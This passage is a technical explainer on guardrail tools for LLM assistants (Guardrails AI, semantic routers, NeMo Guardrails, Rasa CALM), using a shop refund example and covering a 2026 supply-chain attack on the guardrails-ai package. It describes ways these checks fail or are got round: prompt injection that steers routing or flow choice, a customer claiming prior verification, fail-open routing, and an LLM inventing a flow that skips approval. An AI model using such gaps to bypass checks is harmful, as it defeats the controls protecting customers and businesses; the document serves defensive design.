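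The range check also doesn't confirm that order 58213 belongs to the customer. A custom validator could do this by looking up the order's owner and comparing it with the logged-in account's ID, which the program would pass through `metadata`. To catch two refunds of $170, the validator would also need the shop's payment records, because a Guard's history covers only its own calls.

The developer has now written the shop's permission check in ordinary code, and the Guard mainly provides a place to run it. Using the Guard can still be worthwhile if it already handles the shop's other checks, or if a separate policy engine will use the result as evidence. But if another part of the program calls `issue_refund` without going through the Guard, the library won't detect it.

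### The attack of May 2026

A guardrail library runs inside the application it protects, often with access to the same passwords and keys. On May 11, 2026, an attacker exploited this by publishing a malicious version of `guardrails-ai` (0.10.1) on PyPI. According to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

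The security company SafeDep compared the malicious version with the genuine 0.10.0 and reported in *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) that the attacker had added 15 lines to one file and changed nothing else. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran a second program. They ran when an application loaded the library, not when a developer installed it, so a security scan that tested only the installation would have missed them. SafeDep could not recover the second program, but an entry from Google's open-source security team in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) describes a worm that steals credentials and spreads to other packages the victim can publish.

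The campaign that hit Guardrails AI also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, and the AI company Mistral's Python package. The attacker didn't use Guardrails AI's normal release process, and SafeDep could not determine how they obtained permission to publish.

The maintainers told users to replace any credentials that an affected machine could reach. They also cancelled every API key for Guardrails Hub and for Snowglobe, the company's tool for testing agents with simulated users. CraftedSignal's *Malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 Package Published to PyPI* (2026) dates the incident to May 13. A clean version, 0.10.2, followed on June 4, according to Snyk's *guardrails-ai*.

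The maintainers found no sign that anyone had extracted user data through their systems, and no requests to their servers from the malicious version. This is only mildly reassuring, because the added code contacted the attacker's server and could work without contacting Guardrails AI's.

### The Hub flaw and the move to PyPI

On June 29, seven weeks after the attack, OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities, listed a separate flaw. *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. When a developer installed a validator from the Hub, the installer downloaded a description of the package and ran the script it named, without checking it. Anyone who could publish a malicious validator on the Hub could therefore run code on the machines of people who installed it.

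OSV lists versions up to 0.6.7, which were already old, as affected. But in June, Snyk listed a code injection flaw in every version, including 0.10.2. If this is the same flaw, updating the library would not have been enough, and the safe course was to stop using the Hub installer.

The project was about to retire that installer anyway. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* explains that validators are now ordinary PyPI packages, which developers install with Python's standard tools and without an API key. Validator names inside a Guard stay the same, so most existing code needs only a new import line. Installation no longer uses the Hub's script, but it still relies on PyPI, where the attacker published version 0.10.1. A cautious team would specify exact versions and wait a few days before adopting a new one.

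At the same time, the company ended its hosted inference, a free preview service that ran some validators' models on its own servers. Developers who relied on it now have to run the models themselves.

The sources give different dates for the shutdown of the installer, the registry and the hosted models. The migration guide gives August 6, 2026 as the cutoff for all three, and Guardrails AI's *Remote validation inference* gives the same date for the models. AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile checked against the company's own sources on August 28, gives August 25 for all three. The later date is probably correct, because the profile was checked after both dates had passed, while the project's pages announced the shutdown in advance. But none of these sources mentions a postponement, so the date remains uncertain.

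### After the sale to Harvey

On September 9, 2026, Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the purchase alongside a new funding round. Harvey wants to better test and control its agents, which carry out legal work that can last for days. Guardrails AI's founders, Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee, joined with their team to start work immediately on Harvey's own products. In the announcement, Harvey praised the open-source library but did not mention who would maintain it.

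Work on the library appears to have slowed or stopped. In June, Snyk rated the project's maintenance as healthy, and the code had changed the day before. beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated tracker's page from early October, classes the project as "stalling" and dates the last change to August 26, two weeks before the sale. A gap of about six weeks doesn't prove that the library is abandoned, especially while its developers are changing jobs, and work may have resumed since. The Apache licence also allows anyone to copy the code and continue developing it. Still, a company considering the library in December 2026 should check for recent releases and decide who would fix a security flaw if Harvey didn't.

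### LLM Guard, archived in July 2026

Users of a similar library, LLM Guard, had faced this problem two months before the sale. LLM Guard, made by the security company Protect AI, offered 15 checks on a model's input and 20 on its output, including checks for personal data, leaked passwords and injected instructions. Development slowed after Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought Protect AI. Grepture's *LLM Guard Is Archived* dates the archiving of the code to July 9, 2026, 14 months after the last release.

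Developers can still install LLM Guard, and applications that use it will keep running. But now that the project is archived, its original developers will no longer fix security flaws, retrain the models or add patterns for new kinds of passwords and keys. Grepture's account of what archiving means is correct, though the company sells a competing product and has an interest in making this sound urgent. Volunteers have started a fork, and PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* lists a fix for a known vulnerability among its improvements.

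In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt recommends that new projects use a maintained library instead and names Guardrails AI as one. The page dates from late October. At that time, the most recent change to Guardrails AI in beam's records was from August.

Some checks are easier to take over than others when their maintainers leave. The shop could copy the ten or so lines of `NoCardNumber` into its own code and maintain them itself, because card numbers have had the same format for decades. A classifier for injected instructions is much harder to take over, because attackers keep changing their wording and somebody has to keep retraining the model.

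## Semantic routers and NeMo Guardrails, from 2023

Guardrails AI mostly checks text that the model has already written. A developer who knows in advance which questions the model shouldn't answer can use a semantic router to send them elsewhere before the model responds. This resembles intent classification in Rasa, an older framework, but the developer can start with a handful of example sentences per route, without training a classifier.

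### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network called an encoder produces the list, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Aurelio AI's *Overview*, part of the documentation for the open-source library Semantic Router, gives the example of "I need help with my password". Its embedding is close to that of "Can't log in to my account", although they share only the word "my".

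An embedding can also represent an arrow in space, called a vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, A and B, point in the same direction:

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the similarity. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

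### The routing algorithm

Semantic Router works as follows:

1. Before any customer arrives, the encoder turns every example sentence into a vector, and the library stores each vector with the name of its route.
2. When a message arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The library calculates the similarity between the message and the stored examples.
4. It combines the scores for each route into one, for instance by taking their mean or their maximum.
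5. If the highest-scoring route is above its threshold, the library returns that route's name. Otherwise it returns no route, and the program does whatever the developer has chosen as the default.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The refund route has one example, at (1, 0), and the legal route has one at (0, 1). The message about the broken blender, which concerns both subjects, is at (0.8, 0.6). Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and the examples also have length 1, so each similarity is the dot product. The refund route scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and the legal route scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

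The router returns the refund route at a threshold of 0.7 and nothing at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, both routes would qualify, but the router would still return only the refund route because it has the higher score.

When a route has several examples, the way the router combines their scores can change which route it picks. Suppose one route's examples score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and another's all score 0.6. The first route has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5. Using the mean puts routes with varied examples at a disadvantage, while using the maximum means one badly chosen example can send messages to the wrong route.

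Aurelio AI's *Introduction* advertises decisions in milliseconds instead of the seconds an LLM would need, because the router generates no text. The claim is more plausible when the encoder runs on the shop's own machine than when every message must go to a web service and back.

### Selling a Tesla and selling a Polestar

Two sentences can be close in meaning and still need different routes. The project's own demonstration has routes for four makers of electric cars. The assistant may answer questions about BYD, and the program should block or redirect questions about Tesla, Polestar and Rivian. The demonstration uses an OpenAI encoder to compare questions about selling each make of car, and then compares five sentences that are all about BYD. Some of the scores are:

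| Pair of sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Selling a Tesla, selling a Polestar | 0.654 |
| Selling a Tesla, selling a BYD | 0.674 |
| Selling a Tesla, selling a Rivian | 0.693 |
| Selling a BYD, whether the BYD Atto 3 is a good car | 0.607 |
| A request about the BYD Seal, whether the BYD Atto 3 is a good car | 0.483 |

The project describes the Tesla and Polestar questions as extremely similar. Their score of 0.654 is well below that of identical sentences, but higher than nine of the ten scores among the BYD sentences. The subject of selling a car affects this encoder's scores more than the make does.

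This could easily lead a router to block a question the assistant is supposed to answer. Suppose the BYD route had only the three general sentences as examples, while the Tesla route included the question about selling. "Can I sell my BYD?" would score about 0.674 against the Tesla question and at most 0.607 against the BYD sentences, so a router that used each route's best example would pick the Tesla route.

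The project addresses this by adding a second kind of vector. OpenAI's encoder produces dense vectors, which have a value in every position. A sparse vector is mostly zeros, and in the simplest kind each position stands for one word. The demonstration's sparse encoder uses BM25, a long-established search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones, so a message containing "BYD" scores higher against examples that also contain it. Semantic Router's hybrid router combines the dense and sparse scores.

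In the demonstration's first test, the hybrid router gets all four messages right. The next test has 114 messages, 50 of which belong to no route. With thresholds set by hand, the router gets 97 right (85.1%). A fitting function then searches for better thresholds over 500 rounds, and with the best set it finds, the router gets 107 right (93.9%).

These scores are weak evidence of how the router would handle new messages. The function fitted the thresholds to the same 114 messages used for scoring, and 12 of those also appear word for word among the routes' examples. The demonstration never runs the dense encoder alone on this test, so the contribution of the sparse vectors is unknown. None of the 114 messages is about selling a car, which was the original problem. A shop should fit its thresholds on one set of real messages and test them on another.

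### Routing to a topic, a tool or a model

Developers use the term "semantic router" for several jobs. In the shop, a router could pick a topic for each message, and the program would then either send a prepared answer or pass the message to an assistant with instructions for that topic.

A router can also pick a tool. Aurelio AI offers dynamic routes, which generate a function's arguments and call the function, so a message that resembles "I want my money back" could trigger `issue_refund`. This saves the time an LLM would take to choose the tool. The function still needs its own checks, because a message can match the route even when the customer isn't entitled to a refund.

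Other routers pick a model, usually to save money. LLM Semantic Router's *Semantic Router Overview* describes a system that uses a trained classifier to send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. In its example, a company cuts its costs from $3,000 to $720 a day, but the company is unnamed and the prices are for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the example is best read as an illustration.

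AISIX, from the software company API7.ai, is a current example of a gateway, a server that forwards requests from applications to model providers. According to API7.ai's *Semantic Routing*, AISIX embeds the customer's latest message and scores each route by its best-matching example. It then forwards the request to the model for the highest-scoring route above its threshold, or to a default model if no route qualifies.

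The sample configuration sets a threshold of 0.8 for legal analysis and 0.75 for translation. But API7.ai says that related sentences typically score between 0.4 and 0.65 unless they are nearly identical, so many legal questions would go to the default model with these thresholds. AISIX can suggest thresholds by measuring how tightly each route's examples cluster and how far apart the routes are, and a developer can then try out messages before saving the configuration.

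AISIX ignores earlier turns when it chooses a route. If a customer has been discussing a lawsuit and then writes "so should I do it?", the router uses only those five words. If the embedding service fails, AISIX sends the request to the default model unless the developer has chosen to reject it or named a safe model. A shop's routing meant to keep legal questions away from the default model would therefore fail open. API7.ai also warns that hostile prompts can influence the choice of route, and advises developers to run input guardrails first.

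### The refund request gets one route

Suppose the shop has a refund route that leads to its LLM assistant and a legal route that leads to a fixed reply recommending a lawyer. If the router picks the legal route, the customer with the broken blender gets the fixed reply and nobody deals with the $340.

If the router picks the refund route, it still passes the whole message to the assistant's model, which may well answer the question about suing too. The older Rasa would have dropped that question. The fixed reply keeps the model from giving legal advice only when the router picks the legal route.

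Putting two requests in one message can also lower the score for both. In the example with two numbers, a message halfway between the routes is at about (0.71, 0.71). It scores 0.71 on each route, whereas a message about only one of the subjects would score 1. At a threshold of 0.75, the router would return neither route. Real embeddings aren't this tidy, but a long message about several things may not closely resemble any short example.

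The program could accept every route above the threshold, or split the message into sentences and route each one. Accepting several routes requires thresholds low enough for mixed messages to match, which lets in more false matches. Splitting doesn't help with "Can I have my money back, or should I sue?", which is a single sentence. An LLM could separate the two requests, but that would use up the time the router saved.

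The encoder needs the text of the customer's message before the router can choose a route. If the encoder is a web service, the program should mask the customer's card number first so that the number doesn't leave the shop.

A router controls only where a message goes. It doesn't receive the model's reply or tool calls, so it can't stop an unapproved $340 refund or a reply that repeats the card number.

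### NeMo Guardrails: canonical forms and flows

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, also from 2023, combines similarity search with dialogue management. It runs between the customer and the LLM and can control the steps of a conversation as well as the first choice of route. Its developers, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, describe the design in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023). Like Rasa, NeMo Guardrails uses written conversation paths, but an LLM interprets the messages and writes replies.

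NeMo Guardrails replaces intents with canonical forms, which are short phrases that state what a message means, such as "ask for refund". The developer supplies some canonical forms with example sentences, but an LLM writes the form for each new message and may produce one the developer didn't list.

The developer writes flows in a language named Colang, which mixes English with Python. For the shop, part of the file might look like this:

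```
define user ask legal advice
  "Should I sue?"
  "Can I take you to court?"

define bot refer to lawyer
  "I can't give legal advice, but a lawyer can."

define flow legal advice
  user ask legal advice
  bot refer to lawyer

define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  $paid = execute request_refund
  if $paid
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot explain review
```

This is Colang 1.0, the version used in Pinecone's tutorial *NeMo Guardrails*, which features a shopping assistant that declines to discuss politics. In the refund flow, `request_refund` is a custom action written in Python.

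Suppose a customer asks, "Do I have a case against you?" NeMo Guardrails handles the message in three steps:

1. It finds the stored examples most similar to the question and puts them in a prompt with their canonical forms. The LLM then writes a canonical form for the new question, here "ask legal advice".
2. If a flow matches this form, the flow determines the next step, here "refer to lawyer". If no flow matches, the LLM proposes a next step, using similar flows as examples.
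3. If the next step has a prepared message, NeMo Guardrails sends it. Otherwise the LLM writes one.

Rebedea and colleagues present the LLM's freedom in the second step as an advantage. If a travel assistant has a flow for booking bus tickets, the LLM should be able to produce a similar one for flights. For the shop, that freedom is also a risk. If a customer asks for store credit and no flow exists for it, the LLM may invent one that leaves out the approval step.

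The blender message is hard to match to a flow here too. The LLM may reduce it to "ask for refund", so the flow is chosen without considering the legal question. Or it may write "ask for refund and legal advice", which matches neither flow, so the LLM has to generate the next step.

### Five kinds of rail

NeMo Guardrails calls its guardrails rails. The 2023 paper divides them into two main categories: topical rails, which guide the dialogue, and execution rails, which run custom actions such as moderation. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* now divides them into five kinds and uses "execution rail" only for a check on the input or output of a tool or custom action.

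| Rail | When it runs | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the LLM receives the customer's message | Mask the card number |
| Dialog | Once the message has a canonical form | Answer a legal question with the prepared reply |
| Retrieval | After the program fetches documents | Reject a review that claims refunds are pre-approved |
| Execution | Before and after a tool or custom action | Compare the refund with $200 |
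| Output | After the LLM writes a reply | Block a prediction about a lawsuit |

A rail can use a fixed rule or a model. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a rail that checks the user's prompt against a single text pattern. Other built-in rails use trained classifiers or ask an LLM whether a message complies with a written policy. NeMo Guardrails can also run validators from Guardrails AI, so a company can use both.

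A developer can use NeMo Guardrails' checks without its dialogue management. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint that checks a message or the contents of a tool call without requesting a reply from the model.

### The tests of 2023

Rebedea and colleagues tested the dialogue rails on 231 banking messages covering 77 intents. The table shows how often each model produced the right canonical form when all the available examples were in the search index. In the last column, a form that wasn't on the list also counted as correct if its similarity to the right one met a threshold of 0.6.

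| Model | Exact match | With similarity matching |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76% | Not reported |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% |

The exact score for gpt-3.5-turbo was low partly because its wording varied. When a model writes "request money back" instead of "ask for refund", the meaning is right, but the flow doesn't start unless something connects the two phrases.

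Using fewer examples per intent also lowered text-davinci-003's exact score, from 77% to 65% with three examples and to 50% with one. The best score for choosing the next step was 84%.

The moderation rails use an LLM to answer a yes-or-no question. For replies, the question is "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" In a test on 100 harmful and 100 helpful messages, text-davinci-003 on its own blocked 24% of the harmful ones. An input rail raised this to 87%, and adding an output rail raised it to 97%, but the two rails together also blocked 5% of the helpful messages.

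The rails made less difference to gpt-3.5-turbo, which already blocked 93% of the harmful messages without them. With both rails it blocked close to 99%, along with 2% of the helpful ones.

Another rail compared replies with a source text and was right about 80% of the time. A fourth tried to catch made-up answers by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed. The researchers tested it on only 20 questions, so each one counted for five percentage points. The questions had false premises, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. In the paper's main text, the share that gpt-3.5-turbo handled properly rises from 65% to 95%, but the appendix puts the improvement at 25%.

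The three dialogue steps ran one after another, so they took about three times as long as an ordinary model call. They also cost about three times as much. The researchers advised against relying on NeMo Guardrails alone, especially for safety, and recommended using it with models that already had safety training.

The models in these tests are now far out of date, so the tests are a poor guide to the accuracy a shop would get in December 2026. They are still useful for explaining where errors arise.

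### NeMo Guardrails in 2026

Developers can now reduce the number of LLM calls. In single-call mode, the LLM produces the canonical form, the next step and the reply together, though a matching flow still overrides the LLM's choice of step. In embeddings-only mode, NeMo Guardrails takes the canonical form of the closest example without calling an LLM, so the first step becomes a semantic router. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config* describes an optional similarity threshold for this mode. When the closest example scores below it, the toolkit uses a fallback intent if the developer has set one, and otherwise calls the LLM.

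Version 0.21.0 introduced a second engine, IORails, which runs certain input and output rails in parallel to save time. Gitpedia, a mirror of GitHub projects, dates the release to March 12, 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, developers have to switch IORails on, and the toolkit returns to the older engine, LLMRails, if it finds a flow that IORails doesn't support. According to the notes for version 0.22.0, that release added streaming to IORails and made LangChain an optional extra, since NeMo Guardrails can now connect directly to many model providers.

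NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists two built-in rails for tool use, one that validates the calls a model proposes and another that validates the results a tool returns. Both run only on the IORails engine, so they aren't available with the default engine. The setting names are easy to misread because `tool_output` covers the calls and `tool_input` covers the results.

If the fallback still works as it did in version 0.21.0, a single unsupported flow could return the application to LLMRails and leave it without these tool checks. A developer should attempt a forbidden call and confirm that the program blocks it.

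Running rails in parallel has another drawback when one of them changes the message. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that the result can then depend on which rail finishes first. For example, if the shop masks the card number in one rail while another sends the message to an outside service for a safety check, the second rail could send the original number before the first has finished. Running the rails in sequence, with the masking first, avoids this.

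When a developer turns on streaming for output rails, the default setting sends text to the customer before the rails have checked it. The rails then check the reply in chunks of 200 tokens, each with 50 tokens carried over from the previous one. The shop can have the rails check each chunk before it is sent by setting `stream_first` to false.

### When the choice of rule is statistical

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the effectiveness of NeMo Guardrails depends closely on its search for similar examples. Baracaldo (2026), a researcher at IBM, develops this criticism in *From Alignment to Access Control*. She calls enforcement soft when it relies on a model, and she considers NeMo Guardrails soft both because it selects a policy by similarity and because it enforces that policy by prompting an LLM.

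Baracaldo particularly criticizes using similarity to settle conflicts between policies. Conventional access-control software can have an explicit rule for these conflicts, such as that a denial always overrides a permission. NeMo Guardrails has no such rule for when the blender message could fit either the refund flow or the legal flow, so an extra sentence about court might change which flow runs.

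She calls the search stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part, but this no longer fits the default settings. NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* describes an exact search, which should find the same neighbours whenever the message and the examples are the same. A modified form of her criticism still holds. Closeness in meaning is evidence that a rule applies but doesn't guarantee it, so an exact search can still find the wrong example, and will then find it every time.

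Baracaldo's description of enforcement is also too broad. If a flow leads to a prepared message, NeMo Guardrails sends that message word for word. An input rail with a fixed pattern checks every message, whichever flow it resembles. Baracaldo credits the toolkit with a layer of defence outside the model, and she accepts soft enforcement where a policy is too vague for a fixed rule. The ban on legal advice is such a policy. A dialog rail that catches most legal questions, backed by an output rail that checks the replies, is a reasonable way to enforce it.

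The $200 limit is different because it is exact. If the shop writes it only as an approval step in the refund flow, it applies only when NeMo Guardrails recognises a refund request. The message "I'd rather have the $340 than another blender" might not match, and the LLM would then choose the next step. The best model in the 2023 banking test chose the wrong step for about one message in six. The code that compares the refund amount with the limit therefore belongs inside the custom action, here `request_refund`, as in the older Rasa.

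## Rasa with language models and written flows, 2023 to 2026

Rasa's 2023 redesign, CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), uses an LLM to interpret what the customer writes and ordinary code to carry out the task, following steps that a developer has written. NeMo Guardrails, also from 2023, lets an LLM choose the next step when no written flow matches, but CALM does not. CALM's LLM replaces the intent classifier in older versions of Rasa. It produces commands instead of a label. These are short instructions to the dialogue manager, such as to start the refund flow or to store 340 as the amount.

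### From message to command

Bocklisch and colleagues describe four steps for each message:

1. **Model:** The LLM receives the conversation so far, the descriptions of the flows and the slots that the current flow needs. It writes a list of commands, usually between one and three.
2. **Rule:** The dialogue manager checks the commands and updates the conversation state.
3. **Rule:** If the customer has strayed from the task, for instance by correcting an earlier answer, the dialogue manager adds a built-in flow for that situation.
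4. **Rule:** The dialogue manager runs the current flow until it needs another message from the customer.

The 2024 paper lists seven commands. The messages here are examples from the shop.

| Command | Effect | Message that might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| `StartFlow(refund)` | Starts a task | "I want my money back" |
| `SetSlot(amount, 340)` | Stores a fact | "It cost $340" |
| `CancelFlow` | Stops the current task | "Forget it" |
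| `Clarify(refund, replacement)` | Asks which task the customer means | "blender" |
| `KnowledgeAnswer` | Searches the shop's documents | "How long do refunds take?" |
| `ChitChat` | Handles small talk | "Busy day?" |
| `HumanHandoff` | Passes the conversation to a person | "Let me talk to someone" |

The LLM can write several commands for one message, so the developer no longer needs a combined intent for every pair of requests. In one of the paper's examples, a bank customer changes the amount of a transfer to $45 and asks for their balance in the same message, and the LLM writes one command for each request.

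How the LLM interprets a message also depends on which flows exist. In an example from Rasa's documentation, a customer types only "card". If the bank has several flows about cards, the LLM asks which one the customer means, but if it has only one, the LLM starts it. A shop's assistant with a refund flow and no replacement flow might therefore start a refund for someone who typed "broken blender" and wanted a new blender.

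If an assistant has hundreds of flows, their descriptions may not fit in one prompt. CALM can then shortlist the flows whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the latest message, much as a semantic router would. The LLM can't choose a flow that isn't on the list. According to the paper, a shortlist of 20 always included the right flow. But the banking assistant in the paper had only 14 flows, so if the test used that assistant, the shortlist would have included every flow.

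### A refund flow with a branch at $200

The shop's refund flow might look like this:

```yaml
flows:
  refund:
    description: give a customer their money back for an order
    steps:
      - collect: order_number
      - collect: amount
      - action: check_owner
        next:
          - if: not slots.is_owner
            then:
              - action: utter_cannot_verify
                next: END
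          - if: slots.amount > 200
            then:
              - action: request_approval
              - action: utter_sent_for_review
                next: END
          - else:
              - action: issue_refund
              - action: utter_refunded
                next: END
```

A `collect` step prompts the user for a slot's value if the slot is still empty. The custom action `check_owner` compares the order's owner with the logged-in account and stores the result in `is_owner`. The dialogue manager then takes the first branch whose condition is true. Actions whose names begin with `utter_` send prepared replies.

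The developer also writes the questions and gives each slot a type, but the flow needs no example messages or training conversations. The flow leaves out the customer's side of the conversation.

This flow always goes to `request_approval` when `amount` is above 200, because CALM, unlike the older Rasa, has no trained policy that could choose the payment at the wrong point. The shop should still check the amount again inside `issue_refund`, because a colleague may later write another flow that calls it.

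The LLM must not be able to fill `is_owner`. Otherwise, a customer could write "you've already verified me" and the LLM might store `true`. `check_owner` would overwrite that value here, but a flow that skipped the check when `is_owner` was already `true` would accept it. Rasa has controlled slots for this purpose, which get their values from custom actions, buttons or steps in the flow, not from the customer's text (Goerz, 2025, *Behind the Release Notes*).

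### The stack, and the broken blender

The dialogue manager keeps active flows on a stack, a list in which the last flow added is the first to run. When a customer digresses, it puts the new flow on top and pauses the old one, keeping its slots intact. When the new flow ends, the old one continues from where it stopped.

Suppose the shop also has a flow called `legal_question`, whose only step sends the prepared sentence about consulting a lawyer. The customer reports the broken blender, asks for $340 back on the card ending in 1111 and asks whether to sue. The assistant asks for the order number, but the customer first wants to know how long refunds take, and gives the number only in the third message. If the refund flow goes on the stack before the legal one, the conversation runs as follows:

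| Message | What happens | Model or rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | The LLM writes `StartFlow(refund)`, `SetSlot(amount, 340)` and `StartFlow(legal_question)` | Model |
| | The dialogue manager stores 340 and puts both flows on the stack | Rule |
| | The legal flow sends its sentence about lawyers and ends | Rule |
| | The refund flow resumes and the assistant asks for the order number | Rule |
| Second | The LLM writes `KnowledgeAnswer` | Model |
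| | Rasa retrieves the returns policy, and an LLM writes an answer from it | Model |
| | The refund flow resumes and the assistant asks for the order number again | Rule |
| Third | The LLM writes `SetSlot(order_number, 58213)` | Model |
| | `check_owner` confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer | Rule |
| | 340 is above 200, so the refund goes to an employee and the customer gets a prepared reply | Rule |

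Both of the customer's requests get an answer, provided the LLM writes all three commands in the first turn. Leaving one out does little harm. If the LLM omits the legal flow, the customer hears nothing about suing, but the shop still hasn't given legal advice.

The card number is less well protected. It isn't stored in a slot or included in any prepared reply, so the assistant won't repeat it in those replies. However, the LLM still receives it with the rest of the conversation. Rasa can anonymise stored conversations later, but an outside model provider would already have the number by then. The shop should therefore mask it before the first LLM call.

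### Corrections, interruptions and other detours

A flow describes only the case where the customer answers every question. For everything else, CALM has built-in flows called patterns. Rasa's list includes patterns for corrections, interruptions, cancellations, skipped questions, small talk, internal errors and handing over to a person.

In the paper's example of a correction, the assistant asks a customer to confirm a transfer of $100 to John. The customer writes, "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110". The LLM has to recognise the new amount and write a `SetSlot` command. The correction pattern then updates the slot, tells the customer about the change, and asks them to confirm the new amount. The developer doesn't write any correction handling for the transfer flow.

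A developer can replace a pattern by writing a flow with the same name. For example, Rasa suggests asking the customer to confirm a correction before the slot changes. This would be sensible for the refund amount, since a change from $340 to $140 also removes the need for an employee's approval.

Rasa's *3.12 Launched* describes a release, from 2025 or earlier, that gave developers settings to block unwelcome digressions during a flow. The release also let them validate a slot as soon as the customer fills it, so the shop can reject an order number with too few digits immediately instead of three questions later.

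### Prepared, rephrased and generated replies

CALM sends prepared replies by default. These can sound stiff, so Rasa offers an optional rephraser, which has an LLM rewrite a reply to suit the conversation. In the paper's example, a customer asks to add a partner to a credit card, and the rephraser changes "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card."

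That is a better reply, but Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing can change the meaning. The shop's "An employee will review your refund" might become "Your refund is on its way once an employee has checked it", which sounds like a promise. A developer can change the rephraser's prompt and limit which messages it rephrases. The shop could use it for greetings and small talk but not for replies about refunds and lawyers.

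Previously, an error from the LLM provider could leave the rephraser calling the model repeatedly while the customer waited. According to Rasa's change log, version 3.20.6 (October 27, 2026) sends the original reply instead.

Answers from documents involve more generated text. After a `KnowledgeAnswer` command, Rasa searches the company's documents using the customer's message. It can display the passages it finds or have an LLM write an answer from them. Displaying them is safer but often clumsy. For example, a customer who asked about blenders may get three paragraphs on returning furniture.

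### The experiments of 2024

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with intents and once with CALM. It was for an account with travel rewards and could transfer money, order replacement cards and search for hotels, among other tasks. The CALM version used GPT-4 to write commands and had 47 slots. The test conversations had 2 to 19 turns, with an average of 7.8.

A breakdown by kind of conversation shows where CALM's lead of 68 passes to 34 arose:

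| Kind of conversation | Number | CALM passed | Intent version passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| Correction | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Digression | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Cancellation | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Input validation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unclear request | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The two versions did almost equally well when the customer simply answered the questions. In the other 47 conversations, CALM passed 44 and the intent version 12. CALM's built-in patterns explain much of the gap, since the developers of the intent version had to write their own handling for each kind of detour.

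Input validation is the group closest to a guardrail, and CALM only tied with the older design there. Five conversations are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the tie makes sense because an LLM mainly helps with understanding a customer's answer, which is a separate job from checking whether the answer is acceptable.

The researchers were surprised by how well GPT-4 handled corrections, because earlier studies had found LLMs poor at them. They attribute this to CALM's easier task, in which the right value usually appears word for word in the conversation and the LLM only has to copy it into a command.

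GPT-4 is now several generations old. Goerz (2026), in *Behind the Release Notes*, reports that GPT-5.2 and the Claude models of that spring wrote commands more accurately than GPT-4o in Rasa's own tests, but gives no scores. The company also says that fine-tuned models with as few as 8 billion parameters can write the commands, a question the 2024 paper left for later work.

### Can CALM rule out hallucination?

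Rasa's product page lists hallucinations among the things a company avoids by separating language understanding from decisions. Its documentation also states that the system can't generate responses beyond those already designed. *ADL*, a 2025 paper that presents a different language for building chatbots, makes the more modest claim that CALM follows predefined logic "to reduce hallucination".

The stronger claim is right about one kind of error. The LLM's commands can only start existing flows and fill existing slots, so it can't invent a step, skip the approval or act on a made-up refund policy. This is an advantage over an agent with the policy in its prompt.

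It doesn't cover errors in the commands themselves. If a customer writes "I'd rather have the $340 than another blender" and the LLM starts the replacement flow, CALM will correctly execute the wrong flow. The LLM may also store the wrong value. If a customer paid $340 for two blenders and only one is broken, it may store 340 when the customer wants 170. Slot validation can reject an amount of "blue" or −5, but it can miss this error because 340 is a valid number.

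A confirmation step catches many of these mistakes. The flow can show the customer the order and the amount and ask for a yes or no before it pays. If the customer types the answer, an LLM has to interpret that too. A button is safer because it can fill the slot without a model.

The claim about responses no longer holds once a developer turns on the rephraser or lets an LLM write answers from documents, because both produce text that nobody at the company has approved. The shop then needs an output check again, such as a topic validator from Guardrails AI, to enforce its ban on legal advice.

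Bocklisch and colleagues also argue that the design makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection. This is true of the order of the steps, but an attacker could still get the LLM to start any flow with any values it can set. Often this gains the attacker nothing, because an honest customer can ask for the same things. It matters if the developer relies on the LLM to restrict certain flows to certain people. For example, a flow called `staff_discount` needs its own check that the customer is an employee, because the flow's description only guides the LLM.

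### Autonomous steps since Rasa 3.14

Rasa 3.14, released in October 2025, relaxed the separation between language and decisions. A flow can now include an autonomous step, in which an LLM agent takes over for part of the task. Goerz's reason is that a fixed list of steps works badly for customers who are comparing products or looking for an appointment, because they change their minds and ask follow-up questions.

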